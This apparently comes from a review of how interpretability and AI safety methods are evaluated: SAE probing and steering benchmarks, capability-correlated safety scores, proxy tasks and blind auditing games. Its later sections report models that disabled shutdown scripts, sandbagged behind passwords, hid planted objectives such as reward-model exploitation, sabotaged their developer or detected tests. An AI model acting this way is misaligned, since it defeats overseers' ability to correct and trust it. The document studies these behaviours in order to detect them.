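This result supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The baseline scored 0.999, so the experiment could show that SAEs were worse or about equal, but could hardly have shown that they were better. The researchers had also used SAEs to clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two original datasets seemed to respond to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. Without that cleaning, the linear probe would presumably have learned to rely on question marks too and transferred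 less well.

Smith and colleagues wrote that they had become less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder (SAE) should outperform the alternatives on this task, and that a single negative result should not change anyone's view very much. But this result, together with similar findings elsewhere, led the team to do less SAE research.

### AxBench

People want to use SAE features both to detect concepts and to change what a model writes by turning a feature up. *AxBench* (2025) tests both uses on the same 500 concepts. In the detection task, a method has to separate text that contains a concept, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge, from text that doesn't. In the steering task, the model has to work the concept into its answer to an ordinary instruction.

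A second language model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for whether it includes the concept, whether it follows the instruction, and whether it is fluent. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

score = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency),

and it is zero if any rating is zero.

Suppose the instruction is to explain how to cook rice and the concept is the Golden Gate Bridge. A very strong steering vector produces an incoherent answer that covers both the rice and the bridge, so it is rated 2 for the instruction, 2 for the concept and 0 for fluency. The ordinary average of these ratings is 1.33, but the harmonic mean is 0 because high ratings on two measures can't make up for a zero on the third. A flawless recipe that never mentions the bridge also scores 0. A weaker vector that produces a clumsy but readable answer is rated 2, 2 and 1, which gives a score of 3 ÷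 (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 1.5.

The main averages, over two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, were these:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering vector | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
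| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Prompting was the best way to steer, followed by fine-tuning. ReFT-r1, which the same researchers introduced, narrowed the gap. The simplest vector, a difference of average activations, was the best detector but steered poorly. Using labelled examples to choose the SAE feature greatly improved detection but did not improve steering. A feature that activates on text about bridges does not necessarily make the model write about bridges when amplified.

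A steering score of 0.165 is very low, about what a method would get if one answer in nine scored 1.5 and the rest scored zero.

The 500 concepts came from the published labels of SAE features. This does not necessarily favour SAEs, because language models wrote those labels, and where a label is wrong, the SAE has to steer towards something its feature never represented. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of the concepts are very narrow and that the instructions are a random sample, not designed to test particular concepts.

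### How the steering results changed in 2026

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, attributed the problem to the labels and replaced them. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through Gemma-2-9B and used the posters' own tags, such as "baseball", as labels. For every SAE feature, they measured how well its activity predicted each tag. They dropped tags with few posts and features with little effect on the model's output, then steered with the 50 best feature-tag pairs.

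On several forums the SAE features scored about as well as the LoRA result from AxBench and far above the original SAE scores, but still below prompting. This is good evidence that some SAE features steer well and that the original test underestimated them, but it doesn't show that SAEs match fine-tuning. The AxBench researchers chose the concepts first and then looked for an SAE feature for each, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts based on the best features. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that the new ones were easier, and Jørgensen and Hansen didn't retrain the LoRA on them.

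They also put more work into tuning than AxBench, which used five examples to choose the SAE's steering strength. They generated 20 answers at each of 20 strengths for every feature, and used cross-validation to avoid scoring a strength on the same answers they used to choose it.

The LoRA score may be out of date. LoRA averaged 0.615 in the original table, but the LoRA in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* scored 0.914 on Gemma-2-2B. The training set-ups differ, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, a gap that large is a reason to rerun a baseline instead of copying its score from an older paper.

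Other work also suggests that people had been choosing SAE features badly. The usual method ranks features by some statistic and steers with the top few. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested random subsets of the highest-ranked candidates and found that some steered better than the top few did. Trying many random subsets is a form of tuning, so a fair comparison would give the competing method the same number of tries.

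*Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (2026) reports a more direct win for sparse features. The researchers steered a model towards six levels of thinking from a scheme that teachers use, from "remember" to "create", and scored the answers with the AxBench method. Optimising sparse features gave the highest score on five of the six levels. The nearest simpler alternative ran the optimisation on dense activations. Sparse features beat it by 0.950 to 0.907 on "understand", but only by 1.399 to 1.389 on "evaluate", a lead too small to count for much without an error bar.

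The challenge to prompting came from steering vectors that don't use SAEs. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) first measured how a steering prompt changes a model's activations. They took an answer the model had written under the prompt, ran it through the model with and without the prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The difference was large at some tokens and close to zero at others. An ordinary steering vector imitates this poorly because it has the same strength at every token. They therefore trained a vector whose strength depends on the activation at each token, using examples in which prompting had worked. It outperformed existing steering vectors on three benchmarks and compared favourably with prompting on AxBench and a test of steering personas.

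A ranking by score also leaves out the work of tuning each method. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* that choosing the strength of a trained steering vector usually means generating hundreds of steered answers for every new vector. They train the strength and the direction together, so tuning happens only once for each layer of a model. They also apply the vector only to a few tokens of the prompt, not to the answer. On AxBench, this beat vectors that act on the whole text.

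The low steering score for SAEs in 2025 was partly due to poorly labelled and poorly selected features, and prompting is no longer clearly ahead of every steering vector. But most of the improved methods rely on labelled examples or on answers written under a prompt. One of the main reasons to use an SAE is that it learns without labels, and this advantage is lost if finding its features requires labelled data.

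### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Probing and steering are tasks with an obvious measure of success. Many interpretability researchers instead want to know which parts of a model produce a behaviour and what those parts represent. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which has two tracks for comparing methods that address these questions.

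The circuit track asks for the components and connections that matter most for a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a proposed circuit, the benchmark replaces everything outside it with activations from a contrasting prompt that has a different answer. If the circuit really contains the mechanism, the model should still prefer "Mary". The measure is

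faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) ÷ (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the contrasting one, and "empty" means that everything has been replaced. Researchers submit circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. One score rewards circuits that perform the task strongly at every size. Another rewards circuits that behave like the full model, so a circuit that performs better than the model loses marks on it.

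In the causal variable track, researchers locate a particular variable in a model's activations, such as the continent a city is in or the digit carried in a sum. The score is the interchange intervention accuracy from the previous section, the share of swaps that work. Most tasks have a private test set, so nobody can tune a method on it.

Mueller and colleagues found that the best methods for finding circuits either estimated each connection's effect from gradients or trained switches to keep or discard components. For locating causal variables, distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses labelled examples to learn which directions to swap, worked best. SAE features did no better than the model's neurons. In locating a city's continent in Gemma-2, for example, DAS averaged 75% across layers, compared with 66% for neurons and 64% for SAE features.

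*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition on this benchmark that drew ten methods. One team that added non-linear functions to the training of DAS raised the continent score on Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% and the country score from 58% to 70%. With 1,000 test items, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain gains of that size. The same team raised the score on a multiple-choice task from 77% to 81%, but that test set had only 50 questions, so a score of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points. On the carried digit, the simpler version of the team's method scored 53%, compared with 54% for plain DAS.

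More flexible functions also bring back the problem that random controls address, because they may learn the variable themselves and make it appear to be in the model. Arad and colleagues ask for more controls before anyone accepts these gains as discoveries about the model.

In the circuit track, one team averaged several existing methods and another kept only connections whose effect had the same sign across resamples of the data. Both improved on the earlier leaders in some cases, but which method won depended on the score used. On Llama-3.1's multiple-choice task, the second team's circuits were further from the full model's behaviour than those of a basic gradient method (0.45 against 0.09, where 0 is perfect), yet they performed the task more strongly (1.22 against 1.00). Results for the averaging method cover only three of the eleven combinations of model and task, and the competition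 didn't compare running times. The circuit track had three teams and the other track had one, so "state of the art" here means the best of a few entries.

### When a method loses on average but still helps

Most of these comparisons produce an average score, but a method with a worse average can still be an advance. It may need far fewer resources, or work where the usual methods can't.

A technique that is slightly less accurate than the alternative is often still worth having if it costs much less, and linear probes are a good example. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) compared probes with language models that read each prompt and classify it. The best probes did better than the language models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but probes would have been worth having even if they had done slightly worse. If a language model costs 1 unit per prompt and a probe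 costs 1/10,000, classifying a million prompts costs 1,000,000 units with the language model and 100 with the probe. Running the probe on every prompt and sending only the doubtful 8% to the language model costs about 80,100. In the paper, that combination had a lower error rate than either method alone, though with wide error bars. A technique's inventors can make this argument by reporting accuracy and cost together, including the cost of training and tuning.

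The other argument needs a named condition and a test under it. For example, people usually train probes on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, but a company watching for rare misbehaviour might have three positive examples and thousands of negative ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that using all the negatives raised AUROC by 0.045 on spam detection and 0.055 on dishonesty detection when there were 1 to 10 positive examples. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 and 0.007. An average over the whole range would have made the technique look nearly pointless, although it helps in the situation it was meant for.

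They had chosen that situation in advance. Someone who looks for a favourable condition after seeing the results will usually find one. If two methods are equally good and a researcher compares them on 20 separate subsets of the data, there is a 64% chance that at least one subset shows a significant difference at the usual 5% level. Kantamneni and colleagues' toolkit test offers some protection against this. If SAE probes had been useful on a minority of tasks that could be recognised from the validation data, adding the probes to the toolkit should have raised its score.

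Jørgensen and Hansen think prompting may be an unfair baseline for steering, because companies train models to follow prompts. But that argument doesn't help steering much when the prompt is available anyway, and they accept that prompting is the better choice for most practical purposes. Steering can still be useful when an attacker can write in the prompt. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) describes steering vectors that narrowed the gap with prompting on ordinary instructions but didn't close it. When used to stop a model from mentioning a concept, the vectors withstood prompt attacks that got past defences written in the prompt. An average over ordinary instructions would miss that benefit.

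The case for SAEs is strongest when nobody knows what to look for. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only what someone has already thought of. Smith and colleagues doubted that they would have noticed the question marks in their data using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data by hand. Kantamneni and colleagues reproduced their SAE discoveries with logistic regression, but they already knew from the SAE that there was something to find. Such knowledge gives the baseline an advantage, so a fair comparison would give each method to people who hadn't seen the answer.

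## Whether a benchmark measures what matters

A fair comparison shows which method scores higher, but the score may have little to do with the method's purpose. Some metrics never tracked usefulness. Some safety scores rise whenever models become more capable in general. A metric that tracks usefulness at first can also stop doing so once people try to raise their scores on it.

### Reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability scores

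Researchers usually compare SAE designs on reconstruction error and sparsity, the two quantities that training balances. They often measure error by how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the reconstructed activations, and sparsity by L0, the average number of features active per token. It's easy to improve one at the expense of the other, since an SAE that can use 800 features per token will reconstruct activations better than one limited to 50. So researchers train each design at several sparsity levels, plot error against L0, and call a design better if its curve lies below the others.

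Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and measuring progress by their error. They call this a tactical mistake in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. They found designs with lower error, but nobody knew how to tell from a given error what an SAE could do, and zero error, which would be excellent, seems out of reach. This fits Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that newer designs were not significantly better for probing.

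The automated interpretability score measures how well a language model's description of a feature predicts where the feature activates. This is closer to what people want from an SAE. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs with higher scores are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs across three language models, five designs and six sparsity levels, from about 50 to 820 active features. For each SAE, they picked 100 features with descriptions, steered the model towards each described concept, and scored the answers with the AxBench method. They used five instructions to choose the steering strength and five others to test it.

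They then took all 4,005 pairs of SAEs and checked whether the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ summarises this:

τ = (pairs that agree − pairs that disagree) ÷ all pairs,

with a small correction for ties. It is 1 if the two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The result was 0.298, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.42. In other words, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65% of pairs, when a coin toss would get 50%.

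Even that modest link is partly due to sparsity. Among the sparsest SAEs τ was 0.54, but among those with about 520 active features it was −0.22, which isn't distinguishable from zero. The average over the six sparsity levels was 0.17, and its interval also includes zero. The two rankings must therefore have agreed more often on pairs with different sparsity than on pairs with the same sparsity, so the score is less useful for choosing between two equally sparse SAEs than the overall figure suggests.

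The researchers suspected that features with no effect on the output obscured a stronger relationship. They amplified each feature, measured how much the probability of the model's most likely next token changed, and steered with the features that changed it most. This raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B and at least roughly doubled it on the other two models. But τ fell to 0.08, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.22.

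According to the abstract, this selection method improves steering by 52.52% over the best existing one. That number is the difference between the two methods' percentage improvements over SAEs with no selection. Compared directly with the existing method's scores, the new method's were 41%, 37% and 13% higher on the three models, or about 30% on average.

The intervals before and after selection overlap, so the fall in τ doesn't prove that the link disappears. The steering scores also depend a fair amount on luck, because each SAE had its own 100 concepts, some easier than others, and the researchers kept the best-scoring group of features for each SAE. This noise weakens any correlation. Heap and colleagues also found that interpretability scores like this one barely separate trained models from random ones. The study is good evidence against using this score to choose an SAE for steering,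 but much weaker evidence on whether understanding a feature helps.

### Safety scores that follow general ability

A model can score higher on many safety benchmarks just by being more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how common this is. The title is their word for presenting capability gains as safety progress. For example, a company might apply a new honesty technique to a larger model and credit the technique with a higher score on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, when the larger model may just know more facts.

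Their method has three steps:

1. Collect the scores of many models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as mathematics, medical questions and common sense, and rescale each benchmark to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
2. Use principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmarks along which the models differ most. Each model's value on that sum is its capability score.
3. Rank the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compute the correlation between the two rankings (Spearman's correlation).

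The weighted sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation among 26 chat models. The table lists some of the correlations for chat models, with every safety score oriented so that higher means safer.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation | 78.7% |
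| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing under attack | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. By that standard, ETHICS and TruthfulQA also count as capability benchmarks. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of safety benchmarks are closely correlated with general capability and the computing power used for training.

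WMDP scores correlate with capability even more strongly than TruthfulQA scores do, but the correlation is negative. A bigger model will usually score worse on WMDP, so a company can't advertise it as progress on that benchmark.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. For a model that always reports confidence c and is right a share p of the time,

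Brier score = (p − c)² + p(1 − p).

If a model assigns the same confidence to every answer, its Brier score is the squared gap between its confidence and its accuracy, plus accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is right 60% of the time and assigns 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time and assigns 80% confidence is miscalibrated, yet it gets a much better (lower) score of 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure built from the first term alone.

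These correlations compare different models, so they don't invalidate every result on a benchmark like TruthfulQA. If researchers test the same model with and without a technique, differences in model size can't explain a gain, although the technique might still have raised general ability. Ren and colleagues accept that this control works in principle but doubt that researchers will use it consistently. They cite research on image classifiers' robustness to corrupted images, where early metrics controlled for capability but later work gradually stopped using them.

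The correlations are also imprecise. If the 26 models were unrelated to each other, chance alone would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 20 points, so a correlation of −31.4% is compatible with no relationship. The true uncertainty is larger because models from the same company resemble each other.

The later paper *One Capability or Many?* (2026) supports the premise that one general factor explains most differences between models. It reports that a single component accounts for 79.4% of the variance in benchmark scores among frontier models. TruthfulQA mixes whether a model knows the facts with whether it says what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately, testing honesty with prompts that pressure the model to lie. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty.

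*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines benchmarks for agents, which are models that take actions with tools. In one of these, R-Judge, a model labels records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe and receives an F1 score. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" finds every unsafe record, and 52.7% of its labels are correct, so its F1 is 2 × 0.527 ÷ 1.527 = 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, though all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent.

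The AgentHarm benchmark measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries and fails counts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B had the best score of 18 models, 0.89, but the second-lowest score on a test of graduate-level science, so inability may explain part of its AgentHarm result. It also recognised only 4% of the harmless records in R-Judge as harmless, so a developer choosing the "safest" model would reach opposite conclusions about it from the two benchmarks.

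The study also found that some correlations seen in small samples of models weakened or nearly disappeared when more models were added. With seven models, there seemed to be a trade-off between AgentHarm and recognising harmless records, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was +0.02. More capable models also seemed more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios, but the correlation between capability and avoiding such behaviour weakened from −0.44 with 21 models to −0.16 with 40. A correlation from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to how a benchmark behaves on today's models, and it needs to be measured again.

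A score can be independent of capability and still reveal little about harm. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% test only predefined risks and 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels.

The paper's own example shows how much a pass rate can leave out. Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 model, refused 95.1% of hateful or toxic requests and 84.8% of sexual ones. In a large collection of real conversations, sexual content was about 42 times as common as hateful or toxic content. Multiplying the share of each type of request that the model answers by how common that type is gives about 7 answered hateful or toxic requests per 100,000 queries and about 900 sexual ones. (The paper prints 120 for the second figure,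 which doesn't match its own formula.) These figures still don't account for how bad each case is.

### What happens when people optimise a proxy

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Just picking the highest scorer from many variants is enough to cause a mild version of this. Suppose a benchmark score is the sum of a technique's real usefulness and some quirk of the benchmark, and both vary equally and independently. If a researcher tries 100 variants and keeps the top scorer, its score will on average be about 3.5 standard deviations of usefulness above the mean, but half of that lead will come from the quirk.

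In this example the winner is still better than average, but the damage is worse when someone can increase the quirk directly. A developer who trained a model only to raise its R-Judge score could reach 0.690 by teaching it to call everything unsafe, which would destroy its judgement. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss every strategic lie.

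### The case for proxy tasks

Nanda and his colleagues nevertheless want interpretability researchers to rely more on proxy tasks. They care mostly about future models, which nobody can test yet, and they found it easy to fool themselves without objective feedback. They advise picking a "North Star", a stepping-stone goal such as finding hidden goals in powerful future systems, and then a task on today's models that tracks it.

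They judge a proxy by whether success on it would make you believe you had made progress on the North Star. Lower reconstruction error fails this test because they can't name a safety goal that it would bring closer. Extracting a secret goal that other researchers planted in a model does better. So does a task from a project on controlling what models learn, in which researchers had to stop a model from learning a misleading cue that appeared in every training example, without changing the data. A method that can do this might help when developers can't clean their training data.

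A proxy task can also be a single prediction. The team studied a model that was warned, while solving maths problems in a computer terminal, that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation, but its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. If so, telling it clearly that shutdown came first should end the behaviour, and in the team's tests with Gemini it always did. Some of OpenAI's Codex models still resisted occasionally in follow-up work by the research group Palisade, so the explanation may not cover every model.

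### Objections and replies

Critics worry that keeping only the methods that win on benchmarks will filter out methods that build understanding. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than writing a prompt, so researchers may drop a method that revealed something true about the model if a prompt scores as well or better.

The team responds by holding different contributions to different standards. Anyone who offers a new method for a job has to compare it with baselines. Anyone who offers an explanation has to make a non-trivial prediction that could fail, but can choose the task after making the discovery. For example, researchers exploring SAEs found features that seemed to show whether a model knew facts about a person or thing. By steering with those features, they got the model to invent answers, or to say it didn't know things it did know.

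This reply covers explanations that already lead to a prediction, but not work that is still years from one. Even a successful team may need more freedom than the advice allows. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic uses objective tasks mainly for validation at the end. In one project, the group began with the vague question of what the "Assistant" character in a model is, and worked for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. Nanda and his colleagues concede that the project might have failed if it had started from proxy tasks.

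In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts (2025) defends interpretability by citing improvements it has led to. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus used a new way of visualising networks to find a better image classifier. The discovery of induction heads, parts of a model that continue repeated patterns, led to better designs for another type of language model. These examples show that interpretability can improve models, but not how often it does, because Potts leaves out the analyses that produced no improvement. He also counts a lot of informal study of networks as interpretability.

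Potts concedes much more on safety. When an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it through training and the system prompt. In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story. Soon afterwards, Anthropic used steering on Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose misbehaviour score had fallen to 0% because it recognised the tests. Nanda's team counts that use of steering as a safety success story.

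Another objection is that nobody may notice when a proxy stops tracking the goal. The team tells researchers to attack their own proxies regularly, try them on different data, and replace them if they fail, but it doesn't say who should do this, how often, or what counts as failure. A partial safeguard is to keep a second measure of the same goal that nobody optimises. If the first score keeps rising and the second doesn't, the first may no longer track the goal. Lindsey's group did something similar when it tuned its steering to suppress the model's awareness of being tested but avoided tuning for the misbehaviour rate it wanted to learn. Neither measure would catch a failure that appears only in future models.

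The deepest disagreement is about basic science. In the comments on the post, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that important breakthroughs usually come from open-ended curiosity, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of their theories before inventing them. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo clarified that he thought principled work was more reliably beneficial, not that everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence.

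Nanda and his colleagues say the objection might be right, and that some of the field should do curiosity-driven work. But they think too many researchers already do, because such work is the most enjoyable. They suggest limiting free exploration to about two weeks before checking whether it is leading anywhere, with longer periods for slower kinds of research. Newton and Darwin are weak evidence against such a check, since we remember them because they succeeded. The dispute is mostly about how to divide researchers' time, and anyone who claims that a technique works better than the alternatives still needs to demonstrate this on a task.

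### When the model under study is a stand-in

Another problem is that people who use an SAE to study a language model are partly studying the SAE. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. It concerns proxy models, simpler networks that imitate part of a larger one, and would remain even if every proxy task were perfect.

Two systems can give the same outputs but compute them differently. Suppose one program adds the numbers from 1 to 100 one at a time, and another calculates 100 × 101 ÷ 2. Both return 5,050, but someone who read only the second program to learn how the first works would wrongly conclude that the first has no loop. Similarly, a sparse autoencoder with low reconstruction error can rebuild a model's activations in a way the model doesn't, so its features may not exist in the model.

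This matters most when an auditor finds nothing. If no feature or circuit in the proxy looks like deception, the auditor has learned only that the proxy contains none they could recognise. Larger SAEs keep capturing concepts that smaller ones left in the reconstruction error, so a concept's absence from an SAE is weak evidence that the model lacks it. Barez and colleagues suggest swapping activations between runs to check whether the proxy and the original respond alike, and using the same comparison to train more faithful proxies. They also hope for a theoretical limit on how much the two computations can differ at a given reconstruction error, but nobody has one yet.

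## Blind trials and attempts to break a defence

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether the model has no faults or the auditor missed something. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a fault and asking people who don't know what it is to find it. The researchers can then check the answers against the planted fault, so the result doesn't depend on how convincing a technique looks to its inventors. If a technique is meant to protect a model, the equivalent trial is to let someone try to break that protection.

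### Planted triggers in image classifiers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues trained 12 bugs into an image classifier. Each bug made the network give a particular wrong answer when the image contained a trigger. A smiley-face sticker anywhere in a photo made it answer "bullfrog", and a texture like elephant skin over the whole photo made it answer "ice cream". The most realistic triggers were ordinary objects that happened to be in the photo. When a photo contained a fork, the network answered "cicada" about 31% of the time.

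The researchers first gave 16 saliency tools an easy test. Each photo already contained a sticker that the tool only had to highlight, and they scored each map by its correlation with the sticker's true position. Their baseline was an edge detector, the trivial control that Adebayo and colleagues had used in 2018. Only occlusion, which covers one part of the photo at a time and records how the model's answer changes, beat the baseline consistently. Five other tools did modestly better than the baseline on average, and the remaining ten didn't.

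A saliency tool helps only if someone already has a photo that triggers the bug. Feature-synthesis tools don't need such a photo because they generate pictures that push the network towards a chosen answer. Casper and colleagues tested seven existing synthesis methods and two of their own. They showed the pictures to 1,000 people, who had to pick the real trigger from eight options. One group of 100 saw pictures from all nine methods, and each of the other groups saw pictures from only one.

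Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People using the best single method were right 47% of the time, and those using all nine together were right 49% of the time, which isn't significantly better. If everyone who didn't recognise the trigger guessed at random, 47% correct means that about 39% recognised it, since (0.47 − 0.125) ÷ 0.875 = 0.39. Results also varied widely between triggers. With the best method, 98% of people identified the fork but only 1% identified a jaguar-fur texture.

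The trial was blind, but Casper had helped to invent the best-performing method in 2021, so an independent test would be useful. Casper and colleagues planted four more triggers, kept them secret and offered prizes to outsiders. The multiple-choice format also makes the task much easier than real debugging, where there is no list of eight options to choose from.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

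A trial can also ask whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do. Colin, Fel and colleagues ran such a trial with 1,150 people in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2022). Participants studied five images with the model's answers, then predicted its answers on seven new images, and repeated this twice. Some also saw saliency maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the test, because a map can give away the answer without teaching anything about the model. The measure was

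utility = accuracy after studying with explanations ÷ accuracy after studying without them.

In the first task, the model told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. People who studied without maps predicted its answers 61.6% of the time, and those who studied GradCAM maps predicted them 82.5% of the time, a utility of 1.34. In the second task, on two families of leaves that can't be told apart by shape, the best methods reached 1.13. In the third, the model often confused two species of fox, and no method helped. Maps that had nothing to do with the model didn't help in any of the tasks, so the gains didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

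Researchers usually score saliency maps by faithfulness, for example by deleting the pixels a map marks as important and measuring how far the model's confidence falls. In this trial, the faithfulness scores didn't predict which maps would help people, and some of the least useful methods had the best scores. Colin and colleagues suspect the maps failed on the foxes because they show which parts of an image the model uses, but not which features of those parts matter. If the shape of the ears matters, highlighting the ears doesn't show which shape belongs to which fox.

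### Auditing games

In 2025 Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an auditing game with a language model. They trained the model to get high scores from reward models, the systems that score answers during training, even by exploiting flaws in those systems. They also trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

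The three successful teams had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only send the model prompts. This fits the idea that deeper access helps, but four teams are too few to establish it. Even if access made no difference and exactly one team failed, there would be a one in four chance that it was the team with the least access.

The game provides even less evidence about interpretability on its own. The teams used SAEs alongside other techniques, and the successful teams could also search the training data for suspicious documents. To learn what SAEs add to such a search, researchers would have to give the data to all the teams and SAEs to only some of them.

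There were also no harmless models in that game, so an auditor was not penalised for being too suspicious. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), by Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, included some. Sandbagging means that a model hides what it can do during a test. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. Comparing scores with and without the password proved that these two were holding back. The other three performed normally but had odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which the red team had added to mislead the auditors.

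The auditors, or blue team, spent 160 person-hours on the models and classified only one of the five correctly. They missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three harmless models as sandbaggers. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average, but would do at least as badly as the blue team about 19% of the time. Linear probes for deception correctly flagged one sandbagger, but the decoys' odd habits also triggered them.

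In a second phase the blue team could also train the models. Training on a single correct answer from the test brought out the sandbaggers' full ability. But some harmless models also improved, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The blue team still got only two of the five right. The technique is therefore more promising for removing sandbagging than for detecting it.

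The auditors in Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did much better. A person working with an automated agent identified all three models that Anthropic researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and flagged neither of two harmless ones. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. But the researchers hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result is evidence only about overt sabotage.

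### AuditBench

People can't play the same auditing game again once they know the answer, and skilled auditors are scarce. Researchers have therefore started to use language models as auditors. One such agent, from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. An agent can repeat an audit hundreds of times, so researchers can give it one tool at a time and measure the difference each tool makes.

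Sheshadri and colleagues did this on a large scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic researchers propose. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They also trained the models not to confess. The milder version of this training only used examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger version also penalised confessions.

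The auditor, an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses. An audit counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent audited every model 16 times with each tool. The table gives some of the averages.

| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and bulk generation of user messages | 53.2% |
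| Chat and bulk answers with preset openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and transcripts from Petri, an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Chat and a steering vector for honesty | 22.3% |

With each of the three best tools, a second language model writes many varied inputs and the agent reads the target's outputs, without examining the target's internals. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three kinds of sampling scored between 34.5% and 35.0%, no better than chat. So most of the benefit came from having the tools supply the inputs.

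The five tools that use a model's internals helped in only one of the four training conditions. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations and had the milder training, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models with the stronger training. An evaluation that used only the first kind of model would have made the tools look much more effective.

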